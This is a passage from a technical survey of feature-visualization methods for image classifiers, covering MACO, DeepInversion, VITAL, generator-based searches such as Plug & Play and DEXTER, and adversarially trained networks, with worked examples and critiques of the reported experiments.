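Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which says where its peaks fall. If an object moves across an image and whatever leaves one edge comes back at the opposite edge, only the phases change. Fel and colleagues cite experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Their method, MACO, fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of photographs and searches over the phases φ alone:

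x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), where r is the average magnitude of each wave in photographs

The search can't add energy to the fine waves, however large the gradient in that direction. MACO also needs fewer random changes. At each step it adds a little noise and crops the image to a random piece, on average about a quarter of the whole.

Fel and colleagues tested images made for a vision transformer on six other classifiers. Depending on the classifier, 48 to 84 percent of MACO's images received the intended label, compared with 25 to 62 percent for the ordinary Fourier form. In another study, 174 people saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to choose the copy that would activate a class output more. People who had seen MACO images chose better than those who had seen Fourier-form images. The Fourier-form images gave no significant advantage over seeing no images.

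Making the images more realistic lowered the class score. On another transformer, the average logit was about 5 with random crops and noise, 8 without the crops and 12 without either. Removing them also moved the images further from real photographs in the network's hidden activations.

Fixing the magnitudes also gives every class the same amount of fine detail. This may be too much for a balloon against a clear sky and too little for chain mail. MACO averages the pixel gradients over all the steps and makes the pixels with low averages transparent, to hide areas that the search hardly used. In the study, the images worked about equally well with and without this mask.

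### DeepInversion: matching stored statistics

The constraints so far apply to pixels or waves. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) instead constrains the network's hidden activations, and it requires no photographs. Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations during training and keep a running record of each channel's mean and variance. Anyone who has the trained network also has this record.

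The method, DeepInversion, optimises a whole batch of images at once. Besides the usual classification loss, total variation and L2 penalty, it minimises

R(x) = Σ ‖μ(x) − m‖ + Σ ‖σ²(x) − v‖

where the sums run over the layers, μ(x) and σ²(x) are the means and variances of the channels for the current batch, and m and v are the stored values. This discourages images that raise the class score by driving hidden channels to levels that photographs rarely produce.

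Yin and colleagues made images for a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and had four other networks classify them. Those networks gave the intended label to between 80 and 94 percent of the images, compared with between 7 and 28 percent when the images were made without the statistics. Yin and colleagues also trained a new network on 140,000 of the images made with the statistics, and no photographs. It correctly classified 73.8 percent of real ImageNet photographs, compared with 77.3 percent for the original network. This is good evidence that the images contain much of what the classifier uses. But as with the clothing pictures that taught a network to read digits, the information may be spread over the whole set and hard to see in any one image.

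Many of the images also had a fitting background, such as clouds around a balloon or water around a catamaran. The backgrounds were simpler than in photographs, often plain green for grass or blue for sea, and the colours were similar from image to image. Yin and colleagues suggest that the network may ignore background detail, or that the uniform starting noise may have made the results uniform. Comparing different kinds of starting noise could help separate these explanations.

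The stored record covers all classes together, so it can be a poor match for a single class. Suppose a channel responds with 10 to dumbbells and 0 to the other 999 classes. If all classes are equally common, its stored mean is 0.01. A batch containing only dumbbells would have a mean of 10, so the penalty would push the response down, even though real dumbbells produce it. Mixing classes in a batch reduces this problem. Görgün and colleagues found that DeepInversion depends heavily on the batch. CLIP correctly labelled 29.9 percent of the images made in batches of 64, but only 4.7 percent of those made one at a time.

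### When a class has several appearances

A constraint can make an image look more natural without determining which appearance, or facet, of the class it shows. ImageNet's "bell pepper" photographs include red, green and yellow peppers, whole or cut, alone or in piles. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, suggest that a search from noise may start building a red pepper in one corner and a green one in another, since both raise the same logit. The result mixes facets that no photograph would combine. It can also leave facets out, because a search that is already building one kind of pepper is unlikely to switch to another.

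They gave each search a starting image from one facet:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class and record the 4096 activations that each produces in a late hidden layer.
2. Reduce these activations to two coordinates, so that photographs the network represents similarly lie close together.
3. Divide the photographs into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
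5. Run the usual search from each average, with total variation and jitter.

For "grocery store", this gave separate images of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the front of the shop. The network's top labels for two of the produce images were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. Many photographs in the class show rows of fruit, so the images reproduced an ambiguity in the data.

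An average of 15 photographs already has the colours and rough layout of its facet, and some of these may survive the search. Mordvintsev and colleagues had seen that the starting image strongly affects the result. When they amplified a network's responses to ordinary photographs, horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects. One check would be to maximise an unrelated class from the same average. Anything that appears in both results probably comes from the starting image.

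*Feature Visualization* describes a way to get variety without photographs. It optimises several images together and rewards them for differing. For each image, the program computes a table G of how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places:

G(i, j) = Σ over positions of aᵢ · aⱼ

where aᵢ is the activation of channel i. The diversity term is minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the images' tables. Suppose that channel 1 responds with 2 at the first of two positions and 0 at the second. If channel 2 responds with 2 only at the second position, the table is (4, 0; 0, 4). If it responds with 2 only at the first, the table is (4, 4; 4, 4). The cosine similarity of the two tables is 0.71, so the term rewards showing two features apart in one image and together in another.

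In an ordinary search, one hidden unit appeared to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur. The photographs that activated it most strongly were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. But the diversity term can add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, and it doesn't always divide a class as a person would. For a unit that responds to balls, the images did not clearly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. The term also doesn't guarantee that every facet will appear.

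Nguyen and colleagues also tried to get one object per image instead of many fragments. They began with a heavy blur, which gave a single vague shape in the middle, and then sharpened the centre more than the edges. This makes better pictures, but it could hide a real property of the classifier, because extra copies of a pattern often raised the network's confidence in the fooling-image experiments.

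### VITAL: matching photographs of the class

Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, doesn't maximise the class score at all. Instead, it searches for an image whose hidden activations have the same distribution as those of real photographs of the class. The comparison works channel by channel:

1. Run 50 random training photographs of the class through the network.
2. For each photograph, sort the channel's activations at all positions from lowest to highest.
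3. Average the 50 sorted lists, lowest with lowest and highest with highest, to get a target list t.
4. Sort the current image's activations in the same way to get a list z.
5. Change the pixels to reduce the mean squared difference between the two lists.

The sort-matching loss for one channel with n positions is therefore

L = (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − tᵢ)²

and VITAL adds up the losses over the channels in five parts of the network, from early layers to late ones. It can also include small total variation and L2 penalties.

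Sorted lists contain more information than the means and variances that DeepInversion matches. For example, a channel's target list might be (1, 1, 1, 5), with a strong response in one place, while an image with a repeated pattern might give (0.27, 0.27, 3.73, 3.73). Both lists have a mean of 2 and a variance of 3, so DeepInversion's penalty cannot distinguish them. The sort-matching loss is about 2.5, which pushes the search away from the repetition.

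Sorting discards the positions of the activations, so (5, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 5, 1) match the target equally well. Only the deeper layers, whose units respond to larger arrangements, can therefore keep the parts of an object in place, and they don't always do so. Görgün and colleagues report a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure, and people found complicated objects such as ambulances and vacuum cleaners hard to interpret.

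### VITAL's scores and user studies

Görgün and colleagues compared the methods on three convolutional networks and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. DeepInversion could not run on the transformers because they have no batch-normalisation layers. The table gives the percentage of images for which CLIP chose the right class name.

| Network | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Real photographs |
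|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 12.9 | 29.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 7.2 | – | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 3.9 | – | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.5 | – | 56.0 | 65.8 |

On ViT-L-16, VITAL's images did better than real photographs. This may be because an image that matches an average of 50 photographs is more typical of the class than any one of them.

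ResNet50 gave the intended label to 99.9 percent of the images VITAL made for it, 100 percent of DeepInversion's and 29 percent of MACO's. DeepInversion has an advantage on this test because it optimises the class prediction directly. FID measures the distance between two sets of images in a network's hidden activations. By this measure, DeepInversion's images were also closer than VITAL's to real photographs on both networks where DeepInversion could run. On ResNet50 the distances were 36 for DeepInversion, 59 for VITAL and 361 for MACO. FID favours DeepInversion and VITAL because both methods match hidden activations.

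In one study, 58 participants rated how well each picture matched a class name. VITAL received far more high ratings than MACO or DeepInversion. Participants also described pictures in their own words, and a language model measured how close each description came to the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of either other method. This second task is more convincing because participants didn't know beforehand what they were supposed to see.

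However, both tasks measure whether people can recognise the class, so an ordinary photograph of a dumbbell would score very well without explaining anything about a network. A second study, with 42 people, came closer to testing whether the images explain the network, using the covered-photograph task from the MACO study. For four class outputs, people chose correctly every time with VITAL and with DeepInversion, 93 percent of the time with MACO and 90 percent with the Fourier form. With so few classes and such high scores, the study can't show whether VITAL or DeepInversion is better.

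### The cost of needing examples

VITAL ordinarily uses training photographs, but other photographs of the class can replace them if the originals are private or lost. With photographs from ImageNet's test set, CLIP's score for ResNet50 fell only from 66.6 to 61.6 percent. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set, CLIP's score fell to 47.3 percent, but ResNet50 still gave the intended label to 99.9 percent of the images. The label a network gives its own image is therefore a weak check on what the image shows.

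A deeper problem is that the image may reflect the photographs more than the classifier. In its standard form for classes, VITAL doesn't use the final layer, which turns the hidden activations into logits. With the same reference photographs, swapping the final-layer weights for "dumbbell" and "teapot" wouldn't change the picture of a dumbbell. If most of those photographs contained arms, the picture would probably contain one too, even if arms had no effect on the logit. An arm in a VITAL picture would therefore be much weaker evidence about the classifier than the arm in the *Inceptionism* pictures, where the search was raising the class score.

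Görgün and colleagues partly address this by weighting each activation by its relevance to the chosen output, estimated with layer-wise relevance propagation. They use these weights for hidden units but not in their standard class images. When they tried them on "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image kept the cap but lost the stem. They describe the choice as a trade-off between readability for people and faithfulness to the network. The weights also introduce the weaknesses of relevance propagation, several variants of which failed the randomisation tests described earlier.

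Finally, VITAL has the same limit as ranking examples. Its images must resemble the reference photographs, so they can't show how the classifier responds to anything very different.

### What a constraint can hide

Constraints that need no examples can also remove things the classifier uses. Let a be the strength of an object's outline in an image and b the strength of its fine texture, and let the logit be 2a + 3b. If the length of (a, b) is limited to 10, the image with the highest logit has a = 5.5 and b = 8.3. Now count texture ten times as heavily in the constraint, so that a² + (10b)² can be at most 100. The image with the highest logit now has a = 9.9 and b = 0.15. The texture has almost vanished, although the classifier gives it more weight than the outline.

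Fel and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for MACO. An image may have to depart from the spectrum of natural photographs to show a spurious feature, and it would then score worse on their own quality measures. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a scale from weak to strong constraints. A generator trained on photographs lies towards the strong end and can produce far more realistic pictures.

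It is therefore worth repeating a search with several constraints and reporting the logit each time. If the arm appears with each of total variation, jitter and the Fourier form, no single constraint is likely to have produced it. But the classifier may still use a feature that disappears under one of them. Blurring, for example, removes the fine cross-hatching on a dumbbell's grip but leaves a large, smooth shape such as an arm. One could test whether the network relies on the cross-hatching by smoothing it away in real photographs and measuring how far the logit falls.

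## Searching through an image generator

Hand-written constraints capture only a few properties of photographs. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) instead used an image generator as the prior. A generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. The search adjusts the code rather than the pixels, so it can return only pictures that the generator can produce. These pictures looked far more like photographs than earlier optimised images, but it was harder to tell whether a feature came from the classifier or the generator.

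### Changing the code instead of the pixels

The generator reverses part of a classifier. CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, has a late hidden layer that represents each photograph by 4096 activations, and the generator learned to reconstruct the photograph from them. Training rewarded pictures whose pixels and hidden activations were close to the original's, and pictures that a second network, the discriminator, could not distinguish from real photographs. Generators trained against a discriminator belong to the family of generative adversarial networks (GANs).

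Let h be a code, G(h) the picture it produces and S_c the classifier's score for class c. The search looks for a code with a high S_c(G(h)). Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, and let J be the table of how fast each pixel changes with each entry of the code. The update is

h ← (1 − λ)h + η Jᵀg

where η is the step size. Each entry of Jᵀg adds up, over all the pixels, the effect of one code entry on a pixel times the effect of that pixel on the score. The factor 1 − λ is the familiar L2 penalty, which now fades the code instead of the image. One backward pass through both networks computes Jᵀg. The search otherwise works as it did on pixels, except that each step also clips every code entry to the range that photographs usually produce.

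Changing one code entry alters many pixels together, so the search no longer builds a picture out of separate specks. Many results, such as the one for "table lamp", showed a single whole object. Codes from earlier, convolutional layers gave repeated fragments instead. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each entry of such a code describes only a small region, so nothing determines whether the picture should contain one robin or four.

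They chose the settings that gave the best-looking pictures and found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was. Picture quality fell for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, whose designs differ from CaffeNet's. The generator was trained on CaffeNet's activations, so a poorer picture for another network doesn't mean that network has learned less about the class.

### The linear classifier with a generator

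The linear classifier from the start of this report shows what the generator contributes. Suppose again that the second entry of every realistic input is half the first. A perfect generator then needs a code of only one number:

G(h) = (2h, h)

For the generator's output (2h, h), the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ becomes 6h − 4h = 2h. After subtracting a penalty of 0.25h², the score is highest at h = 4, which gives the input (8, 4). This input resembles the data, unlike (6, −8), which the search over x₁ and x₂ returned.

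But the scores x₁ and 2x₂ also become 2h, so the search returns (8, 4) for all three classifiers. The classifier x₁ ignores the second entry, so the 4 in its optimised input comes from the generator. The original classifier even counts that entry as evidence against the class.

Nguyen and colleagues' image for "lawn mower" contained grass, which they took as a sign that the classifier responds to grass. That inference would be reasonable for a search that starts from random pixels, but a generator trained on photographs of mowers may draw grass whether or not it raises the classifier's score.

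### Class, realism and noise

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, put this search and the earlier ones into a single probabilistic framework. They write the joint probability of an image x and a class y as

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Here p(x) is high for realistic images, and p(y|x) is the classifier's probability for the class. For a fixed class c, the probability of an image given the class is proportional to p(x) p(y = c|x). Maximising the logarithm of this product gives the single most probable image, as Montavon and colleagues had noted. Adding noise at each step lets the search wander among probable images instead:

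x ← x + α ∇log p(x) + β ∇log p(y = c|x) + noise

The α term makes the image more realistic, and the β term makes it more typical of the class. The noise, with standard deviation γ, encourages variety. Earlier methods correspond to particular settings:

| Method | Realism α | Class β | Noise γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior, as in many fooling images | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L2 penalty | λ | 1 | 0 |
| Generator search of the previous paper, applied to h | λ | 1 | 0 |
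| Plug & Play, applied to h | 0.00001 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁷ |

The second row follows from the bell-curve assumption behind the L2 penalty. If the pixel values have variance s², then log p(x) is −‖x‖²/(2s²) plus a constant, and its gradient is −x/s². A step in that direction turns x into (1 − α/s²)x, which is the fading that Simonyan and colleagues' penalty produces. Blur and jitter act as rougher versions of the realism term. (The match with earlier work isn't exact, because many of those searches raised the logit and the framework calls for the log-softmax.)

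A bell curve is a poor description of photographs, so Plug & Play learns the realism term from data. It trains a denoiser R, a network that receives a noisy input and tries to return the clean one. When the added noise has a small variance σ²,

∇log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ²

We can check this with a number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with variance 4. With added noise of variance 0.01, the best denoiser multiplies its input by 4/4.01, so it turns 2 into 1.99501. The formula gives −0.00499/0.01 = −0.499, which is close to the true gradient of −2/4 = −0.5. A denoiser therefore corrects an input in the direction of more probable inputs.

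The best version of Plug & Play applies this to codes, using the generator and CaffeNet together as the denoiser. It produced more varied pictures than the earlier generator search, which tended to reproduce the composition of the nine photographs that activated a unit most. For a hidden unit known as a face detector, the new pictures included human faces, dog faces and the windows of a house.

The framework explains what each term does, but the pictures are not a fair sample from p(x|y = c). A fair sample would require equal weights on the realism and class terms, and noise matched to the step size. Nguyen and colleagues gave the class term 100,000 times the weight of the realism term and used almost no noise, so how often a facet appears in the pictures doesn't show how probable it is.

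A generator also doesn't prevent fooling images. When the target was a sentence from a captioning network, Plug & Play sometimes produced unrecognisable pictures with high scores. Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, found a similar problem with a classifier that detects singing in short clips of music. They maximised the logit plus a weighted log-probability of the code. The worst of their 27 settings gave logits of up to 78 and extremely sparse sound patterns unlike any real recording.

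To choose among the settings, they compared the logits of 50 optimised clips with those of the 50 real clips that scored highest. If the two groups have means m and m′ and variances v and v′, the distance between them is

D = (m − m′)² + v + v′ − 2√(vv′)

For example, means of 10 and 12 and variances of 4 and 1 give D = 4 + 4 + 1 − 4 = 5. A low D guards against optimised inputs that are too weak or far too strong, but it doesn't show which parts of an input came from the generator.

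### A captioner that described birds on empty branches

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues used the generator search to find images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search returned branches and trees, but no birds, even though the same generator could draw birds and had produced clear pictures of a brambling, a small finch.

They then tested the captioner on real photographs. It correctly described one of a bird on a branch. When they removed the bird with Photoshop, the captioner still described a bird. This is much stronger evidence than the optimised images because the edit changes one thing in a real photograph and doesn't involve the generator.

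The edit doesn't show which part of the captioner is at fault. The part that processes the image may respond to branches as if they were birds, or the part that writes the sentence may have learned that captions about branches usually mention birds. Nguyen and colleagues leave both possibilities open. One could stop the caption just before the word "bird" and measure that word's probability for the edited photograph and for a plain grey image. If the probability is equally high for both, the sentence-writing part is probably responsible.

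The search exposed a similar fault in a video action classifier, which hardly used the order of events. The optimised videos looked like unrelated frames of the same activity. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed the fault by shuffling the frames of real videos, which usually left the network's top label unchanged.

### Networks trained on colour-swapped images

In the 2016 generator paper, Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the pictures show what the classifier responds to or only what the generator tends to produce. They trained three new networks with CaffeNet's design, each on 2000 classes. The first 1000 classes held ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other 1000 held altered copies. One network's copies had their quarters rearranged, another's had swapped colours, and the third's were blurred.

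The colour swap moved each pixel's blue value to the red channel, its red value to green and its green value to blue. An orange pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 50 becomes red 50, green 200 and blue 100, which looks green.

The same generator produced pictures with natural colours, sharp detail and, often, whole objects for the ordinary classes, but cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail for the altered classes. So although it had learned from ordinary photographs, it can't have imposed natural colours or whole objects on every picture.

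This is good evidence that the pictures can reflect large differences between classes. It is weaker evidence about an ordinary network, because these networks had to distinguish each normal class from its altered copy. A network has to learn how the parts of a goldfish fit together to tell a normal goldfish from a cut-up one. A classifier trained only on normal photographs may never need to learn this, so the experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary network has learned the shape of a whole bell pepper.

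Their survey presents the colour swap as a way to find a programming error. Suppose a program accidentally swaps the colours of every image before passing it to the network, in both training and testing. The accuracy may look normal, and a heat map shows where the network responds but not to which colours. The optimised image could reveal the error if the search works on the input after the faulty step. If the search also runs through that step, the picture will probably look normal, because the program turns normal colours into the swapped ones that the network responds to most strongly.

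A further experiment tested why some generated pictures didn't show a typical view of their class. Only 2 percent of the "school bus" training photographs showed the standard view of a whole bus, compared with 31 percent for "table lamp". For school buses and four other categories, Nguyen and colleagues moved the standard-view photographs into a separate class, then trained a new network. The same generator then drew whole buses for the new bus class and partial or unusual views for the old one. The earlier pictures apparently lacked typical views because of the training photographs, not because of a limit of the generator.

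### Diffusion models as generators

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, objected that a GAN restricts the search to what its training data contain, and so may miss unfamiliar biases. The objection is partly right, because the earlier generator did badly with people and giraffes, though it could draw scenes such as jail cells that ImageNet has no class for. Pennisi and colleagues instead used a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. A diffusion model also depends on its training data but covers a much wider range of scenes.

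The search adjusts the prompt t. For a class c, it minimises

average over z of −log p(c | G(z, t))

where z is the starting noise and G(z, t) the finished picture. The program draws new noise at every step. If it used the same noise throughout, the prompt would fit that one picture and fail with other noise.

For "padlock", the pictures showed a pattern of wood and no padlock. To detect such cases automatically, the method generates ten pictures for a hidden unit that matters to the class, and a second model marks the pixels that belong to the class object. If their average share of the picture is below a threshold, the method labels the unit spurious. This rule can wrongly label a unit spurious if the second model doesn't recognise a close-up of a padlock's surface. It can also miss a spurious unit, because the generator may add a padlock to a wooden door when the two often occur together.

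The optimised prompt consists of free numbers that need not match any words. People can look at the pictures but can't read the prompt.

### DEXTER, step by step

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, made the search choose real words. Each step works as follows:

1. Take the sentence "a picture of a … with … and …", with up to six blanks.
2. Put a list of 768 adjustable numbers in front of it, and let BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, choose a word for each blank.
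3. Give the completed sentence to Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, and generate a picture.
4. Run the picture through the classifier and compute −log p for the target class.
5. Send the gradient back through all the networks and change only the 768 numbers.

Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step, so it has no useful gradient. DEXTER handles this with the Gumbel-softmax, which picks a word at random, weighted by BERT's scores, but calculates the gradient from a smooth approximation.

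Even so, the gradient that reached the 768 numbers was often too small to guide the search. DEXTER therefore records the word with the lowest average loss so far for each blank, and also rewards BERT for predicting that word. With several blanks, this raised the share of pictures that the classifier assigned to the target class from 12 to 75 percent.

To write a report, DEXTER collects 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to the class. A vision-language model, ChatGPT-4o mini, describes each picture in one sentence. A second copy of the model receives the class name and the 50 descriptions. It writes a report on the features that seem to matter and concludes whether the class is biased. The second copy has no access to the pictures or the classifier, so its general knowledge of the class can also shape the report.

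### Results on Salient ImageNet, Waterbirds and CelebA

Salient ImageNet labels the five most important hidden units for each class as core (part of the object) or spurious. Carnemolla and colleagues chose 15 classes with only core units and 15 with only spurious ones. For each class, they generated 100 pictures from a prompt and counted how many were assigned to the class by a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. The table gives the average percentages.

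| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| ChatGPT's description of the class | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| DEXTER's words | 63.0 | 87.9 |

For the core classes, DEXTER's words did barely better than the class name. The 20-point gain for the spurious classes is consistent with the words including context that the classifier relies on, but some words may just help Stable Diffusion draw the right object. DEXTER was also the only method that chose its words by their effect on this classifier, so it should do well on this measure.

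Waterbirds gives a clearer test because its bias is already known. Most of its land birds appear on land and most of its water birds near water. For a classifier trained on these images, DEXTER found words that all describe surroundings: "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, few blonde people are men. For the "blonde" class, DEXTER found "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

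Carnemolla and colleagues used the words to sort the training photographs into groups, such as water birds on land, and trained new classifiers to do well on the group with the lowest accuracy. On Waterbirds, accuracy on that group rose from 62.6 percent with ordinary training to 90.5 percent, and on CelebA it rose from 47.7 to 91.3 percent. Average accuracy fell by about 5 points on Waterbirds and 3 on CelebA. The results are close to those of methods that look for biases in the data. DEXTER needs no photographs to find the words, but sorting and retraining require the dataset and its class labels.

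### FairFace and the 100-person study

FairFace is a collection of faces balanced across seven demographic groups. Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to distinguish people aged 20 to 29 from people aged 50 to 59. One learned from equal numbers of men and women in each age group, and the other from data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one.

The reports on the second classifier did mention these imbalances. However, the report on the younger group listed the imbalance third, as a "slight focus" on men, after concerns about skin tone and idealised faces, neither of which the team had planted. The report on the older group described the pictures' mostly youthful features as a problem. These extra findings might come from the classifier, Stable Diffusion or the language model, and the reports don't show which.

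The team also wrote reports from the real training photographs, and their average similarity to DEXTER's reports was 0.90 out of a maximum of 1. This score is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the reports on the biased and balanced classifiers were to each other, since all the reports follow the same template and discuss the same kinds of feature.

In the first of two parts of a study with 100 online workers, participants compared generated pictures with highlighted regions of real photographs and chose the kind of similarity they saw. They more often saw shared meaning or context in DEXTER's pictures, and shared shape, colour or texture in DiffExplainer's. They chose "none" less often for DEXTER than for DiffExplainer. The answers differed significantly between the methods (p = 0.032). However, the highlighted regions are also attributions, so this part measures agreement between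 two kinds of explanation.

In the second part, participants rated the four FairFace reports from 1 to 5, and the averages ranged from 3.88 to 4.20. But each question told participants whether the training data had a gender bias before asking whether the report identified it correctly, so they could look for a sentence that matched the answer they had been given. A harder test would show them two unlabelled reports and ask which one described the biased classifier.

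### Whether the classifier or the generator supplied a feature

If a generated picture of wood gets a high "padlock" score, that score is the classifier's actual response to the picture. But it is uncertain which parts of the picture raised the score and which are there only because the generator tends to produce them. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful prior increases the risk of confusing the two.

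Carnemolla and colleagues offer two replies. First, they started the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". On average, the classifier still assigned 76.8 percent of the pictures to the target class, compared with 75.4 percent normally, so the starting word matters little. But BERT and Stable Diffusion stayed the same throughout, so the test can't detect biases from those two models.

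Second, they took the most prominent visual cue from each Salient ImageNet report and added it to the prompt "a picture of a [class name]". The average share of pictures assigned to the class rose from 64.7 to 81.1 percent. The share rose for 20 of the 30 classes and fell for three, including "rifle", where the cue was "individuals in dark clothing".

This shows that most cues lead to pictures the classifier accepts, but not that the classifier responds to the cue. For "puck", the classifier accepted none of the pictures generated from the class name alone, but 79 out of 100 when the prompt included the cue. The classifier may rely on the surroundings of a hockey game, or Stable Diffusion may have drawn something else when given only the word "puck" and an actual puck when given the cue.

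Comparing classifiers under the same generator is more informative. In DEXTER's reports, "jeep" was listed as biased for an ordinary ResNet-50 but not for the resistant one. If repeated searches give the same result, the difference must come from the classifiers. "Ballplayer" was listed as biased for all four networks tested. The team suggests that this bias lies in ImageNet, but a bias in Stable Diffusion would also produce the same result across all four.

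Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, build this comparison into the search. For two classifiers f and f′, they maximise

p_f(c | G(h)) − p_f′(c | G(h))

where h now stands for all the adjustable inputs of Stable Diffusion. Anything that raises both probabilities equally adds nothing, so a feature that the generator always draws has no effect unless the classifiers treat it differently.

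Augustin and colleagues compared an ImageNet classifier with a version of CLIP that chooses among the class names. They found that CLIP classified plain waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge" and spoons on wooden tables as "wooden spoon". CLIP made the same mistakes on real photographs of the same kinds of scene. They needed this check because the searches had started from prompts containing the class names, which could have suggested these combinations. A comparison like this can miss a fault that both classifiers share.

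### A control for the arm and the dumbbell

To test whether a classifier put the arm in a picture of a dumbbell, one could keep the generator, the starting noise and the number of steps the same and change only the classifier. One set of pictures would come from the generator with the word "dumbbell" and no classifier. Another would come from searches with the original classifier, and a third from searches with a classifier retrained on photographs in which arms are no more common with dumbbells than with other objects. The counts might look like this (the numbers are invented):

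| Source of the pictures | Pictures with an arm, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Generator alone | 60 |
| Retrained classifier | 62 |
| Original classifier | 90 |

Here the generator accounts for most of the arms, but the original classifier adds about 28 that the retrained one does not. Retraining both classifiers from several random starts would test whether this difference is due to chance. The FairFace experiment already had a suitable pair of classifiers, so counting the men and women in their pictures would have been a more direct test than asking people to rate reports.

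If all three counts were about 60, the pictures would provide no evidence that the classifier uses the arm, but it might still do so. Optimisation produced the same input, (8, 4), for all three linear classifiers, although they use its second entry differently. We can see the difference by changing a real example, (2, 1), where all three score 2. When we set the second entry to zero, the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ rises to 6, x₁ stays at 2 and 2x₂ falls to 0.

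For photographs, this means removing the arm and measuring the logit again, as with the bird on the branch. Diffusion models can make many such edits. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) adds one attribute at a time to photographs and ranks the attributes by their effect on the classifier's score. *DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar approach for microscope images of cells, with a diffusion model trained on such images. Its edits reproduced known effects of a drug, such as a loss of cytoplasm. A diffusion model may also change parts of the image that the edit was not meant to affect, so the earlier check with a background edit of similar size is needed here too.

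## Classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes

Hand-written constraints and image generators restrict the search but leave the classifier unchanged. Ilyas and colleagues argued for changing the training instead, and members of the same team at MIT tried this in two papers. They trained networks to resist adversarial changes, then ran a plain gradient search on them, without blur, jitter or a generator. The search produced recognisable images of classes in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) and for hidden units in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019).

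### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training photographs. Adversarial training, in the form that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) set out, looks for weights that give a low loss even after the worst allowed change δ to each photograph x with label y:

min over θ of average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

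The inner maximisation is a search for an adversarial example, and the outer minimisation is training on the result. For ImageNet, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the procedure was:

1. Take a batch of labelled photographs and add a small random change to each.
2. Take seven gradient steps on the pixels to raise the loss. Whenever the total change becomes longer than ε = 3, shrink it back to that length.
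3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed photographs.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

A change of length 3, spread evenly over 150,528 values, alters each value by about 0.008, or two of the 256 brightness levels.

The linear classifier from the start of this report shows how such training can affect the optimised input. The weights (3, −4) and (0.8, 0.4) give every realistic input the same score. The worst change of length 0.2 lowers the score by 0.2 times the length of the weights, which is 1 for (3, −4) but only 0.18 for (0.8, 0.4). Adversarial training therefore favours (0.8, 0.4), and the optimised input of length 10 becomes (8.9, 4.5), which resembles the data.

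### Class images without an image prior

To make an image of class c, Santurkar and colleagues drew a random starting image x₀ and looked for

x = arg min loss(x′, c), subject to ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ r

Lowering this loss is the same as raising the log-softmax. Each search took 60 gradient steps. All the networks were ResNet-50s. The table gives the limits on the length of the change.

| Dataset | Limit in training (ε) | Limit in the search (r) |
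|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 30 |
| ImageNet, reduced to nine broad classes | 3.5 | 40 |
| ImageNet, 1000 classes | 3 | 40 |

The ImageNet searches could therefore go about 13 times as far as the changes in training.

The team drew the starting images from a multivariate normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the class's photographs. For ImageNet, they fitted the distribution to photographs shrunk to 56 × 56 pixels, then enlarged the samples. Each sample is in effect a random blend of the class's photographs, blurred but with typical colours and a rough layout. The starting point therefore included prior information about the class's images, although the search itself used no image prior.

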